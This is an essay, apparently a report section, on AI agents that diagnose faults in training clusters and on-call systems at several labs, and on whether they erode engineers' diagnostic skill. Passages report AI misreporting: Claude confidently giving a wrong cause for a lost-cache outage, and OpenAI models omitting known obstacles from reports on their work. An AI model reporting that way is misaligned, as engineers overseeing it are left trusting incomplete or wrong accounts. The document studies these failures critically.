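Experience may not help much with a bug nobody has seen before. Zhou and colleagues describe a ByteDance training run on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert flagged an odd pattern in the gradients. Expert developers spent five days repeating experiments, changing settings and swapping GPU programs without making progress. The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first, and it had been in PyTorch for seven years.

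The race corrupted a few numbers on one GPU when rare combinations of tokens came up. When the loss first differed from that of a correct run, it was off by about 0.00001. When the engineers reran the job, the symptoms appeared at different steps and in different parts of the model. The engineers focused on the calculation where the symptom appeared, but the damage had happened in the step before.

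An engineer who had replaced a hundred broken GPUs would have been no better prepared for this bug. That experience wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's summation bug either. Both cases weaken the argument that agents do harm by taking over routine repairs. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues used their tool on ten bugs from open-source projects, including four that had long been unresolved because earlier discussions had settled on incorrect or incomplete explanations.

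Practice might still teach a method that works on unfamiliar bugs. Hugging Face says that teams improve faster when they train models more often, but that every run brings new surprises, even for people who have trained a dozen models. These claims can both be true if engineers learn to change one thing at a time and to distrust whatever they have not tested. The seed bug fits this explanation, since the team didn't need to have seen it before to find it. With the shuffling problem, the engineers recognised something they had met years earlier. Neither case shows how quickly a less practised team would have found the answer.

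ByteDance's engineers needed a more precise comparison than they could make by hand to find their race condition. OpGuard reruns the faulty job alongside a reference job and records a short fingerprint of the numbers going into and out of each major operation. It then finds the first operation where the two differ by even a single bit. In 11 cases with reliable records, engineers without the tool took between four hours and 14 days, with a median of four days. With it, they took between five and 30 minutes. The comparison favors the tool, because the manual times run from the opening of a ticket to a proposed fix, while the tool's times are engineers' estimates that start when they open its display and so leave out the reruns. The reruns would still have to be very slow to close the gap.

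OpGuard is ordinary software. Engineers still choose the reference job, and that choice could determine whether they find a bug like Hugging Face's. They normally start both jobs from the same checkpoint. If Hugging Face's engineers had done that with a split and an unsplit version of SmolLM3, both would have loaded the same badly initialised weights, and the tool could have reported a perfect match.

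## AI agents that diagnose faults in training clusters

ByteRobust and OpGuard follow procedures that engineers wrote in advance. A language model can choose what to examine next and write a procedure for a fault nobody has seen before, so it could take over work that earlier automation left to people. Several companies now use language models to diagnose faults in their clusters, but they differ in how much they let the models do.

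### Three agents and an odd machine

*SIGMA* (2025), a report from Microsoft Research, describes software for training models on new accelerator chips, which fail in ways that nobody has documented yet. Early in the project, a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. Some came with an ambiguous error message, and some jobs hung. A cluster like this should be a good place to learn diagnosis because novel incidents are common.

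Microsoft's diagnosis system uses three agents. The first proposes an explanation, such as a network problem. The second writes and runs a program that tests this explanation against measurements from the machines. The third judges the results. If the same machine stands out repeatedly, the third agent identifies it as the cause. Otherwise, it tells the first agent what was inconclusive, and they try again.

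The second agent's program compares each machine with its peers and with its own past. The machines work in lockstep, so healthy ones should give similar readings at any moment, and each machine's readings should also be similar to those from earlier healthy runs of the same job. If seven machines keep their chips busy 90% of the time and an eighth only 60%, the eighth is suspect, and more so if its figure used to be 90% too. The program reduces these comparisons to a few scores per machine, so the third agent doesn't have to read hundreds of measurements per chip every second.

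The system then isolates the suspect machine and checks whether the job recovers. This is a better test than ByteRobust's removal of a whole group, because it checks whether one particular machine is at fault. The result still isn't conclusive if the job has to restart, since a restart alone can clear a fault. The test also doesn't show what is wrong with the machine.

In July 2025 a job on 2,048 accelerators stopped after many of its processes reported that the loss was no longer a valid number. The bad value had spread so fast that the reports were little help in finding its source. The agents suspected a computing or memory fault and found seven machines whose activity had dropped early. They then checked logs and measurements from recent jobs and chose one machine with repeated odd log entries and the earliest signs of trouble. Isolating it confirmed the diagnosis. Meta's engineers had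 needed hours or days to trace numerical errors to particular machines, but *SIGMA* does not report how long the agents took.

Comparing machines works only if most of them are healthy. If a bug is in software that every machine runs, there are no healthy machines to compare against. Microsoft's engineers took four days to trace one training failure to a numerical bug in the attention code, 11 days to trace another to unsuitable training settings, and 14 days to trace a third to badly chosen starting weights. Like Hugging Face's seed bug, these faults would presumably have looked much the same on every machine. Engineers would therefore still get practice on some of the hardest cases even if the agents handled every faulty machine.

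### Results from before the agents went live

Between March and July 2025, the cluster's average time to recover a job fell from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes, and its longest uninterrupted large job grew from 24 hours to 80. Software resolved 97.83% of hardware failures in July, up from 43.47% in March.

The faster recovery came from rule-based automation that Microsoft introduced in April, and the average had already fallen to 22 minutes that month. The agents were not yet running live, according to an appendix to *SIGMA*. Engineers used them offline to help diagnose faults and write detection rules, and the agents may have contributed some of the later rules.

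Which software did the work hardly affects how much practice engineers get. The share of hardware failures left to people fell from 56.5% to 2.2% in four months. If the number of failures had stayed the same, people would have handled about one twenty-sixth as many by the end of that period. Live agents would mostly take over the investigation of new faults.

### Who learns from a new fault

The agents would also take over the next step, writing a rule that catches the fault if it comes back. One agent proposes a rule as a short program. Another runs the program and fixes any errors. A third tests it on cases that the first agent has not seen, and rejects any version that is less accurate than the last. It also reports which cases the program got wrong, so that the next version can correct them.

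Microsoft tried this on a memory access error that first appeared in April 2025. Either a user's code or faulty hardware could cause it, as with similar crashes at ByteDance. After a code fault, the next job would run normally, but a hardware fault could hang every later job on that machine. Within an hour, after three rounds, the agents had a rule that distinguished the two causes by combining a log pattern with a ranking of the machines by memory readings. Engineers would normally need several days to write such a rule.

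This is a bigger change than the automation at Meta because Microsoft's agents can also write the diagnostic software, which Meta's engineers wrote themselves. *SIGMA* presents the reduced need for expertise as an advantage, and a team with five disruptions a day would probably agree. But an engineer who had spent several days separating the two causes would know what each looks like and might notice a third. Someone who receives the finished rule has no pressing reason to read it, even though it is ordinary code.

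Engineers can also learn from a model. Microsoft's team asked language models about uneven training speed and learned of two causes. One was data from previous jobs that still filled the machines' memory. The other was Python's automatic clean-up of unused memory, which paused different processes at different times. The team fixed both, and average speed rose from 85% to 98% of the peak. The models suggested the causes and the engineers did the rest of the work, so the engineers presumably understand their cluster better than before.

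How much an engineer learns this way depends on the quality of the explanation. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose faults in web services built from many small programs. The agents often named the right component without working out how the fault had spread from it. Naming the component may be enough for a repair, but if engineers learn about faults mainly from agents' reports, they most need to see how the fault spread.

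### A slow run with no alert

*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent has used for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. The system looks for faults that slow a run without stopping it. In one job on 4,096 GPUs, slow steps wasted 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the training compute.

Three automatic checks run at the same time. One measures how long each training step takes, another compares the phases of a step across GPUs that have the same role, and the third compares individual GPU programs. They narrow the search from thousands of GPUs to a handful. Engineers then confirm the cause by reading a detailed timeline of those GPUs' activity and a record of what the CPUs were running.

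The checks can correct people's mistakes. When the steps of a job on about 10,000 GPUs slowed from 30 seconds to more than 90, a separate monitoring system reported that a server's network port was down, and the operations staff scheduled a network repair. But the checks had found eight GPUs that were slow at calculations that involve no communication, which a network fault could not explain. Replacing the affected machines restored the speed.

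In another job, on about 4,000 GPUs, training was slower than expected, but none of the checks raised an alert. Engineers checked the timings by hand and found that one GPU took 173 milliseconds over a calculation that took its peers 92. The checks had missed this partly because the model was training on images of different sizes, so normal timings varied by a factor of two or three. The GPUs also waited for one another at the end of each step, which made their total times almost identical. The engineers compared timelines, established that the other GPUs were waiting for this one, and removed its machine. The run then returned to its expected speed.

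Zhou and colleagues at Tencent write that going from an alert to a confirmed cause "still relies on engineer expertise". They are trying out agents that take the results of the automatic checks, consult records of past faults and run further tools. These agents have cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes, though the paper does not give the number of cases or how often the agents were right. If a run on 10,000 GPUs slows to a third of its speed, two thirds of the GPUs' capacity is wasted, so a diagnosis in three minutes instead of 30 would save about 3,000 GPU-hours.

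However, an agent that starts from an alert would have missed the case where the checks found nothing. Someone had to suspect that the run was too slow and know how to read the timelines. Engineers practice reading timelines when they confirm causes after ordinary alerts, and Tencent's agents would take over that work. This is an argument for the skill claim, not evidence of it, and the argument would be weaker if Tencent had agents inspect healthy-looking runs on a schedule.

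### Faults that the measurements do not show

An agent also needs measurements that show the fault. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 fault-finding methods, most developed for web services, on a system that runs a language model on GPUs. The system was using the model to answer requests, not training it. None of the methods was a language-model agent.

The researchers caused faults by overloading a processor, using up memory, delaying network traffic or halving a GPU's power limit, 30 times each. Each method then ranked six components by how likely they were to be the cause. NSigma, one of the best methods, ranked the right component first in every processor case, 93% of network cases and 70% of memory cases. It did so in only 17% of GPU cases, which is the average expected from guessing among six. The best method on GPU faults scored 37%, and a random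 guesser happened to score 23%.

The GPU with less power produced text more slowly, but the standard readings of its activity and memory use did not change. A language model given the same readings would have had little more evidence of the fault. In a training cluster, a system like Tencent's would probably catch this fault because it times the calculations. But somebody still has to decide what to measure, either before the fault occurs or afterwards. Microsoft's operators can add a new measurement in minutes instead of weeks by editing a settings file, but they need to know which one to add.

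An agent can have the evidence and still fail to diagnose the fault. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests agents on real bugs in distributed systems, such as storage spread over many machines. The agents could navigate a large codebase but were much worse at pinpointing the cause of a bug.

### Permission to act

Microsoft now lets agents carry out some repairs on its AI supercomputers. They handle routine failures, according to the abstract of *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), a talk that Microsoft engineer Diego Iruretagoyena is due to give at QCon AI in mid-December 2026. The agents can take only actions on a fixed list and gain autonomy in stages. The abstract gives no success rates.

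*How NVIDIA Uses AI Agents to Streamline AI Factory Operations* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a more cautious approach on the company's own production clusters. NVIDIA's agents look for causes across the computing, network, hardware and scheduling systems, then recommend a fix in a chat window. The post's summary describes the investigation as read-only, but a diagram includes commands that resolve problems, so some agents may also be able to make changes.

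Baidu uses agents to manage faults on millions of optical links between machines. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* that fault incidents fell by more than 60% over ten weeks. They trained the underlying model on about 1,000 past faults with written reasoning, drawn from seven months of records that included causes and repairs. If engineers made those diagnoses, the agents rely on the engineers' skills, much as Bainbridge described. The system now stores solved cases in its own memory, so later versions will learn increasingly from agents.

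An earlier system, SchedMate, uses a language model to read a failed job's logs and decide whether the infrastructure or the user's program was at fault. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of SchedMate on a cluster of 128 GPUs.

| System | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| *SIGMA*, Microsoft Research, 2025 | Rules detect known faults, remove machines and restart jobs | Use the agents offline to diagnose new faults and write rules |
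| ARGUS, Tencent | Finds slow steps, GPUs and GPU programs; trial agents write diagnostic reports | Confirm the cause |
| NVIDIA's agents | Investigate and recommend fixes | Review the evidence before acting |
| Baidu's agents | Predict and diagnose link faults, suggest repairs | Review critical operations |
| Microsoft's Azure agents | Carry out routine repairs from a fixed list | Take the cases that agents hand over |
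| SchedMate | Diagnoses failed jobs and can restart them after infrastructure failures | Fix bugs in the user's program |

Even simple software can be given permission to act on a training run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a rule used to supervise the training of a model with 375 billion parameters. Every half hour, a program checked the recent loss. If it found ten steps in a row above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, it returned the run to an earlier checkpoint without human approval. It had no safeguard against returning to the same checkpoint repeatedly, which is close to what happened at Lablup. Still, a mistaken rollback only wastes some training, whereas an agent that can run commands freely could do far more damage.

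These reports measure recovery times, the accuracy of the software or the number of incidents, but none measures whether engineers became better or worse at diagnosis. Microsoft Research tracked recovery times every month, so it could have started by checking whether the incidents that people still resolved took longer in July than in March, although July's were probably harder.

Automation may also restore some of the practice engineers have lost. According to Iruretagoyena's abstract, each additional cluster needed more people a year ago, but the work now stays nearly constant as the fleet grows. A team that looks after ten clusters instead of one gets the hard cases from all ten. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, each of eight engineers would get a hard case about every two weeks instead of every five months. This holds only as long as the agents keep passing those cases to the engineers.

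## Anthropic's engineers on call with Claude

The agents at Microsoft, Tencent and the other companies pass their hardest cases to an engineer, but the companies' reports contain little about that engineer's work. Two engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have described such work firsthand. Alex Palcuie helps keep Claude running for its users, and Sachin Malhotra works on the system that tests changes to the company's code. Neither account concerns training runs. *SRE for AI and AI for SRE* (Underwood, 2025), an abstract by another Anthropic engineer, treats those as a separate source of "distributed systems nightmares".

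The two systems put their engineers under different amounts of pressure. Users notice at once when Claude stops answering, so Palcuie resembles Bainbridge's pilot more than anyone who runs a training cluster does. When the testing system fails, developers have to wait to merge their code, which is more like a halted training run.

### Fraud on New Year's Eve

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the software conference QCon London on 17 March 2026, Palcuie says that since January he has turned to Claude before his monitoring dashboards. He learned the system without that help, spending his first three months on call alone, which he calls an effective but really stressful way to learn. When people ask whether Claude now fixes Anthropic's incidents, he tells them it doesn't and points out that his team is still hiring.

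Palcuie divides incident response into four stages, which he takes from a US Air Force colonel who trained fighter pilots. The engineer observes what is happening, orients (works out what it means), decides what to do and acts, then repeats the stages because the situation has changed. Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at observing and "pretty dangerous" at another stage, which his examples suggest is orienting. He calls the other two murky.

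His example of observing comes from New Year's Eve, when few staff were working and requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with internal server errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and it searched the last hour of errors and traced them to the code that processes images, which had been live for weeks without these errors. It then opened several of the failing requests and found exactly 22 images in each. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all had started that evening. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts that someone had created with the same email template, at nine a minute. The other 3,800 had sent nothing since 28 December. Claude told Palcuie that this was fraud and that he should stop looking at the errors.

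Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and filed a bug for the team that owns the code, without calling in the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve. So Claude went further than an experienced engineer would have. But it relied on what engineers already knew, since Palcuie had written it a guide to the path of a request through Anthropic's servers, and it had a company file describing where to find the data. He counts the episode as observing, but concluding that a server error is really fraud is surely interpretation too, so Claude must have some ability at the second stage.

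In another incident, a program in the serving system kept crashing. A colleague who had been on the team for two or three months, and had not yet trained for on-call work, had Claude read the logs. Before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of them, Claude had identified the file and line where the program crashed. Palcuie remarks that the newcomer was more effective than the experienced people, who still felt they ought to read logs themselves.

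### The lost cache

Palcuie's example of bad orienting depends on how a language model writes. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The naive method runs the whole text through the model again for every new token. To write 1,000 tokens this way, the model would process one token, then two, then three, and so on up to 1,000, or about 500,000 tokens in total.

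Servers avoid this with a key-value cache. For each token, the model calculates two sets of numbers, a key and a value, that it uses whenever it refers back to that token. They don't change later, so the server can store them. The server then handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one large calculation and fills the cache. In the second, it writes the reply, processing only the newest token at each step.

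The cache for a conversation can take up gigabytes, and Palcuie describes it as fragile. If a server loses the cache after reading a 10,000-token prompt and writing 500 tokens of its reply, it has to process all 10,500 tokens again before it can continue, instead of just one. If thousands of conversations lose their caches at once, the servers need far more computing power than anyone has set aside, and requests start to fail.

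On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Much of the increase is presumably the servers' own repeated work, so the lost cache causes both the extra load and the errors. But whenever Palcuie asks Claude about such a graph, Claude answers that request volume has gone up and Anthropic needs more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about this fault to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude would still confuse correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations".

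Palcuie thinks a new member of the team would accept this answer immediately. Too many users is an ordinary reason for servers to fail, and it fits the graph perfectly. An engineer would doubt it only if they knew that a server can generate its own load, which Palcuie knows because he has been through this outage many times. Adding servers is the wrong remedy, but it might seem to work, since the extra servers would take on some of the repeated work and the errors might fall. The newcomer would then wrongly conclude that too many users had caused the outage. Counting the messages that users send might separate the two explanations, although people who retry after an error would also raise that count.

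The cache outage extends the fragility claim to failures that people may not notice. In most of the cluster cases, automation fails visibly and hands the incident to a person. Here the agent gives a confident answer, and the person has to notice that it is wrong. An engineer who has lost diagnostic skill, or never had it, would add servers while the cache stayed broken. In a short interview that QCon London published with his talk abstract, Palcuie says that Claude sometimes finds a fault faster than he can and sometimes feels like "an overconfident junior".

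This is one engineer's recollection of one recurring fault, with models from early 2026 or earlier. Palcuie also admits that people make the same mistake when they see two lines on a graph move together and blame the latest software release.

### Deciding and acting

Palcuie gives no separate episodes for the last two stages, but his working habits show what he trusts Claude to do. Anthropic keeps a curated record of its teams' larger changes. If he gives Claude an incident's start time, it can list the changes made around then and look for one that might have caused the incident. Claude tends to say it has found the root cause, but he treats its answer as one of perhaps three possibilities. If the change is easy to reverse, he reverses it and checks whether the errors stop.

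That is a sensible way to use Claude, which is bad at identifying causes, because reversing a change tests whether it caused the problem. It works less well when a cache is lost, because there may be no recent change to undo. In March, people at Anthropic still carried out the repairs. Palcuie compares this with a car at level three of the five levels of self-driving, where the person and the machine share the work. At level four, people would no longer take part in the response at all.

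### The learning problem

Palcuie says he has not resolved the question in his talk that bears most directly on the skill claim. Suppose Claude finds the error and suggests undoing a release, the engineer approves, and the service recovers. Palcuie asks what the engineer has learned. He thinks experienced responders are good at the job because they have gone through painful failures and watched others debug the system, not because they are cleverer than other people. As with ByteRobust's repairs, the engineer finds out whether the fix worked but made no prediction beforehand that the result could test.

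Junior engineers lose practice on the easier incidents, in which they would have had to type the command to undo a release from memory and under pressure. They may then misjudge how to respond to a large incident that the model can't fix. Kalache (2026) makes the same argument from outside Anthropic in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*. Kalache, who designed a self-repairing system at LinkedIn in 2012, says that responders "safely" develop an intuition for how their systems fail by handling routine incidents.

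Palcuie also worries about senior engineers' motivation. He cites the reasoning for having a small team on call often, instead of 50 or 100 engineers who each take one turn a year: people who keep getting woken up will prioritize fixing the cause. If an agent handles the problem at 3 a.m., nobody is woken, and the cause may remain for months. Automation could make a system fragile in this way even if the team's diagnostic skills were intact, which Bainbridge's account of fading skills does not cover.

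Palcuie nevertheless wants the automation to succeed. He calls on-call work a tax on people whose systems are not good enough to run unattended, one that takes away from their sleep, attention and relationships. If agents handled the obvious repairs, engineers could change systems to prevent whole classes of incidents. Prevention also gets senior engineers promoted, since everyone already assumes they can fix an outage.

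These two positions conflict, because automation would give engineers more time for prevention while removing the interrupted sleep that made them care about it. The prospect of promotion may motivate them enough, but it doesn't help them decide which fault to remove first. Records of past incidents can help with that, and Palcuie finds Claude's summaries of them useful for planning the team's work, provided that people have checked the underlying reports.

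He also doubts that incidents will become rarer. In 2023 an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon predicted that cheaper software would lead people to write much more of it, until it became too complex to manage. Palcuie says this prediction keeps him up at night, though he thinks agents might also simplify systems.

### A first responder for code tests

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by Malhotra, is undated. When he wrote it, he had been using Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the messaging program Slack, as a first responder for several months. Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026), so his account is considerably newer than Palcuie's talk.

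Malhotra's team runs continuous integration, the automatic tests that every change must pass before it joins the company's shared code. At ten one night, a colleague told him that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. In the past, he would have opened his laptop and begun an hour of work. This time he asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning, and that it was safe to switch the feature off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

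Claude reads every alert in the team's channels and applies written rules to decide whether to wake someone. One rule is to call the engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned release, and otherwise to make a note. When an incident opens, one agent directs several others, each investigating a different source, such as the logs or recent code changes. The first agent then combines their findings into a report. The median wait for this first report is 14 minutes, and in the quickest cases the agents have identified the root cause within four.

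Those figures measure speed. Malhotra says that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time and that human experience matters, but he doesn't report how often the first analysis is wrong. His only figure for the equivalent time before Claude is the hour he remembers. Anthropic published the article to promote a product, and included instructions for setting it up.

People keep control of most repairs. Claude usually proposes a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. A separate agent with Malhotra's permissions can roll out new features gradually and roll them back if something goes wrong.

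### Lessons in a file

Claude follows written investigation guides, and the guide for one class of bug is 617 lines long. It contains every step that Malhotra takes in a typical investigation. He worked through a real incident with Claude, one exchange at a time, and then had Claude write the guide from what they had done.

Claude also keeps a running file of lessons. After each incident it adds what happened, the cause, the fix and anything worth remembering, and it reads the file at the start of every new investigation. When a pattern comes up often enough, the team moves it into the investigation guide. In Malhotra's favourite entry, Claude wrote "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did" after he had assumed something from a settings file before checking the measurements.

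Files like these do preserve an expert's method. If Malhotra leaves, a colleague who meets that class of bug can still follow his guide, with or without Claude. Many teams have no such guide to follow when their only expert is on holiday. Writing it may also have sharpened Malhotra's own understanding, as building diagnostic tools presumably did for Meta's engineers.

But it is Claude that reads the lessons before every investigation. The engineers have less reason to open the file because they get daily and weekly summaries for handovers. If Bainbridge is right that people retain little without practice, reading it would also teach them less than working on the incidents would have. Claude now also drafts the incident reports, which used to give engineers practice. Palcuie recalls that junior engineers who had played a small part in an incident had to write the report, a chore that taught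 them how the parts of the system fitted together.

The file serves as the agent's memory, but it can't contain the answer to a novel incident. A general lesson, such as checking the measurements first, might still carry over. It would not have stopped Claude from misreading the lost cache, though, because Claude already had the measurements and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

A wrong entry could also mislead later investigations. If Claude recorded a lost cache as a shortage of servers, it would start the next such investigation with that wrong explanation. Palcuie has seen what he calls "a loss of truth" when unchecked incident reports spread through a company. He says Claude's drafts are readable and about 80% right, but they settle on a single cause too quickly and miss history that nobody wrote down, such as why the team never tested its backup database. His team therefore tells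 Claude to mark anything it is unsure of, and does not treat a report as official until a person has resolved every mark. Malhotra's Claude adds its lessons automatically. His team keeps its instructions under version control, so people can inspect and correct them, but he does not mention anyone having to approve an entry before Claude uses it.

### Whether the job improved

Malhotra has no doubt that it did. Claude has taken over the tedious parts, including after-hours interruptions and messages telling colleagues what is broken, so he can concentrate on longer-term changes that make the system more reliable. This is the outcome Palcuie hoped for. It also suggests that engineers may keep working on prevention when they are no longer woken up, at least if they remember what being woken up was like.

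Going back would hardly be possible anyway. Anthropic's engineers ship an average of eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and Malhotra argues that only agents can test code as fast as agents write it.

His account does much less to settle Palcuie's doubts about causation. Anthropic released several new models between the two accounts, and a current one might read the cache graph correctly. But Malhotra's team also has an easier problem. It puts most of its releases behind a switch, so when tests vanish on the day someone flips one, the switch is a likely cause, and the team can check quickly and easily by flipping it back. Blaming whatever changed at the same time will often be right in that setting. A training cluster has faults of both kinds. Engineers can reverse a bad code change in much the same way, but a hang that shows up on thousands of chips at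 once is more like the cache problem.

Malhotra doesn't discuss the learning problem either. He could write a 617-line guide to one class of bug because he had investigated such bugs himself. There may be a guide to the next class of bug too, but if Claude investigates those bugs, Claude will be the one with the knowledge to write it.

### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's staff raised these concerns before either account. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports on a company study that surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53 people. Anthropic found that some feared losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. The company has also run a randomised trial on whether AI help stops programmers from learning.

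A newer study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August, agents under employees' direct guidance were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the study's figure that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

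Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights an estimate that engineering and research staff would each need 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a week. Someone who did nothing else for 40 hours would get through about 9% of it. Engineers therefore have to choose what to read, and the agents don't help much because they can make minor requests sound urgent. One engineer compared them to someone who wants a juice box opened and sounds as alarmed as someone with a bleeding finger. An on-call engineer with this much to read has a strong incentive to approve a plausible fix and move on.

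Infrastructure staff spend 29% of their time managing agents, more than on any other activity. Some of that supervision presumably gives them practice in judging whether an agent is right, which is the skill that the lost cache calls for.

Anthropic has also shifted its hiring away from junior staff. Since early 2025, they have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical staff and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff, according to figures from the study quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The teams that used Claude most had increasingly given it routine coding and bug-hunting, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the same study. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes the shift in hiring to higher "returns on intuition" in an interview described in The Decoder's *Returns on intuition*.

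The company tripled in size over the same period. If its technical staff did too, the number of juniors doubled, and there were about six more-experienced engineers for each junior to learn from, up from about four. That is a decent ratio for a junior engineer. Hochstein worries that the whole industry will eventually run out of senior engineers if it stops hiring junior ones. Anthropic can hire engineers who gained their experience at other companies for as long as those companies keep training them. The operators' skills that Bainbridge said automation relies on would then be skills that other companies had paid to develop.

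Addy Osmani is an engineer on the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In a recent essay quoted in TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, he wrote that nothing in his working day now forces him to think critically, and warned that unused skills will probably fade faster than people expect. 凤凰网's *Anthropic工程师警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the same essay, describes how he thinks this happens. People first hand over a task but still answer for the result. Then they start building on the agent's output without testing it, and eventually they mistake its judgement for their own. For example, someone might read the first report carefully, skim the second and check only the outline of the third. Osmani thinks better models speed this up because they make fewer obvious mistakes, which gives people less reason to stay alert.

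*Agentic Skill Decay* (Osmani, 2026) offers no measurements, and Osmani himself runs several agents at once. It recommends forming a hypothesis before asking the agent, predicting what might fail, and sometimes working through a problem by hand. On Malhotra's team, an engineer has a median of 14 minutes before Claude's first analysis arrives. Writing down a guess during that wait would take almost no effort, far less than a simulated incident, and would give the engineer a prediction to compare with what had actually gone wrong.

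## OpenAI's debugging tests and the fall in requests for help

An engineer who writes down a guess before the agent's analysis arrives is keeping up a skill that people may not need for much longer. The strongest argument against worrying about lost skill for long is that agents may learn to solve the incidents they now hand over. It would then hardly matter that engineers can no longer trace a hang, just as it hardly matters that few programmers can write machine code. OpenAI now tests its models on the kind of task that the designers Bainbridge described had to leave to people.

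### Thirty-two bugs out of 41

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models it released that month, the test uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. A model has to find and fix each bug by searching a large codebase, inspecting the experiment and working out what probably went wrong.

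GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of those models, did clearly better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. In September GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol and scored 78.05%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That score corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. Because the sample is small, Astra's success rate on the company's other hard bugs could be anywhere from about 63% to 88%, assuming these are typical. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, less capable models of the same generation, scored slightly below their predecessors, so a lab that put one of them on call to save money would lose some of the benefit.

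Even so, an agent that solves 78% of the hard cases would take away most of the practice that earlier automation had left. On Meta's figures, each engineer on a rota of eight would investigate numerical errors once every 84 days. If an agent solved 78% of those cases first, the wait would be a little over a year, and if it solved 95%, more than four years. At 95%, the lab would have fewer than two such cases a year and could probably tolerate solving them slowly. The more difficult period comes before that, when agents still leave enough hard cases to cause problems but too few for engineers to learn from.

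How long that period lasts depends on how fast the models improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level for AI self-improvement, the category that covers how far a model can speed up AI research. No earlier OpenAI release had reached that level, and GPT-6 Astra's debugging score was below the threshold the company treats as a sign of High. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists more than one evaluation behind the rating, so the new model may not have improved much at debugging.

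### Bugs that people had already solved

OpenAI needs a known answer to grade the models, so every bug in the test is one that somebody had already noticed and solved. The test can't include bugs that nobody found, or that researchers gave up on and worked around, and those are presumably harder on average. If Hugging Face's engineers had never compared SmolLM3 with its predecessor, their seed bug could not have been in a test like this.

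Six tasks in the evaluation are closer to what those engineers did. They use misbehaving models and faulty training environments from real experiments, and the model being tested has to rediscover the problem "without being prompted about what to look for". A high score on those six would be better evidence than the overall score that agents can take over the engineer's job of suspecting a problem, though six tasks could hardly settle the question.

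OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability because many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but don't need "novel infrastructure". Many incidents fit that description, including OpenAI's own summation bug, which an engineer found by reading code. Some of the worst don't, such as ByteDance's race condition, which took a new comparison tool to find. Agents may be able to build such tools, since Microsoft's already write small diagnostic programs, but a high score on this test wouldn't show that they can.

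The bugs also come from experiments, and diagnosing a fault in a finished experiment is different from keeping a large run going. On a live cluster, the agent would have to decide whether to stop the run, which machines to remove and what to measure next, and a restart might destroy some of the evidence. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model on one GPU. OpenAI cautions that this does not demonstrate an ability to "operate frontier scale pretraining runs", and no other test in the suite puts a model in charge of a cluster either.

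Astra presumably failed to solve nine of the bugs. The pass rate does not show whether it gave up on them or confidently named the wrong cause, as Claude did with Palcuie's lost cache. An agent that gave up on all nine would be much safer to work with than one that gave a wrong explanation for each.

OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a search tool, made the tool unavailable, and checked whether the models said so in their final answers. At maximum effort, the share of answers that failed to mention it fell from 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months later. But according to Mowshowitz, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In an incident, the obstacle might be a machine whose logs the agent could not open. If the agent doesn't mention it, the report looks complete and the engineer doesn't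 know that one of the explanations is still untested.

### The test that OpenAI dropped

By contrast, models scored very low on an earlier test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which required them to explain problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day. At the start of 2026, it was reasonable to conclude from these scores that agents were nowhere near taking over hard diagnosis. But when OpenAI reviewed the test, it found that nobody could have solved some of the problems under the test conditions. It said this made the results harder to interpret, and in July it left the test out of its new suite.

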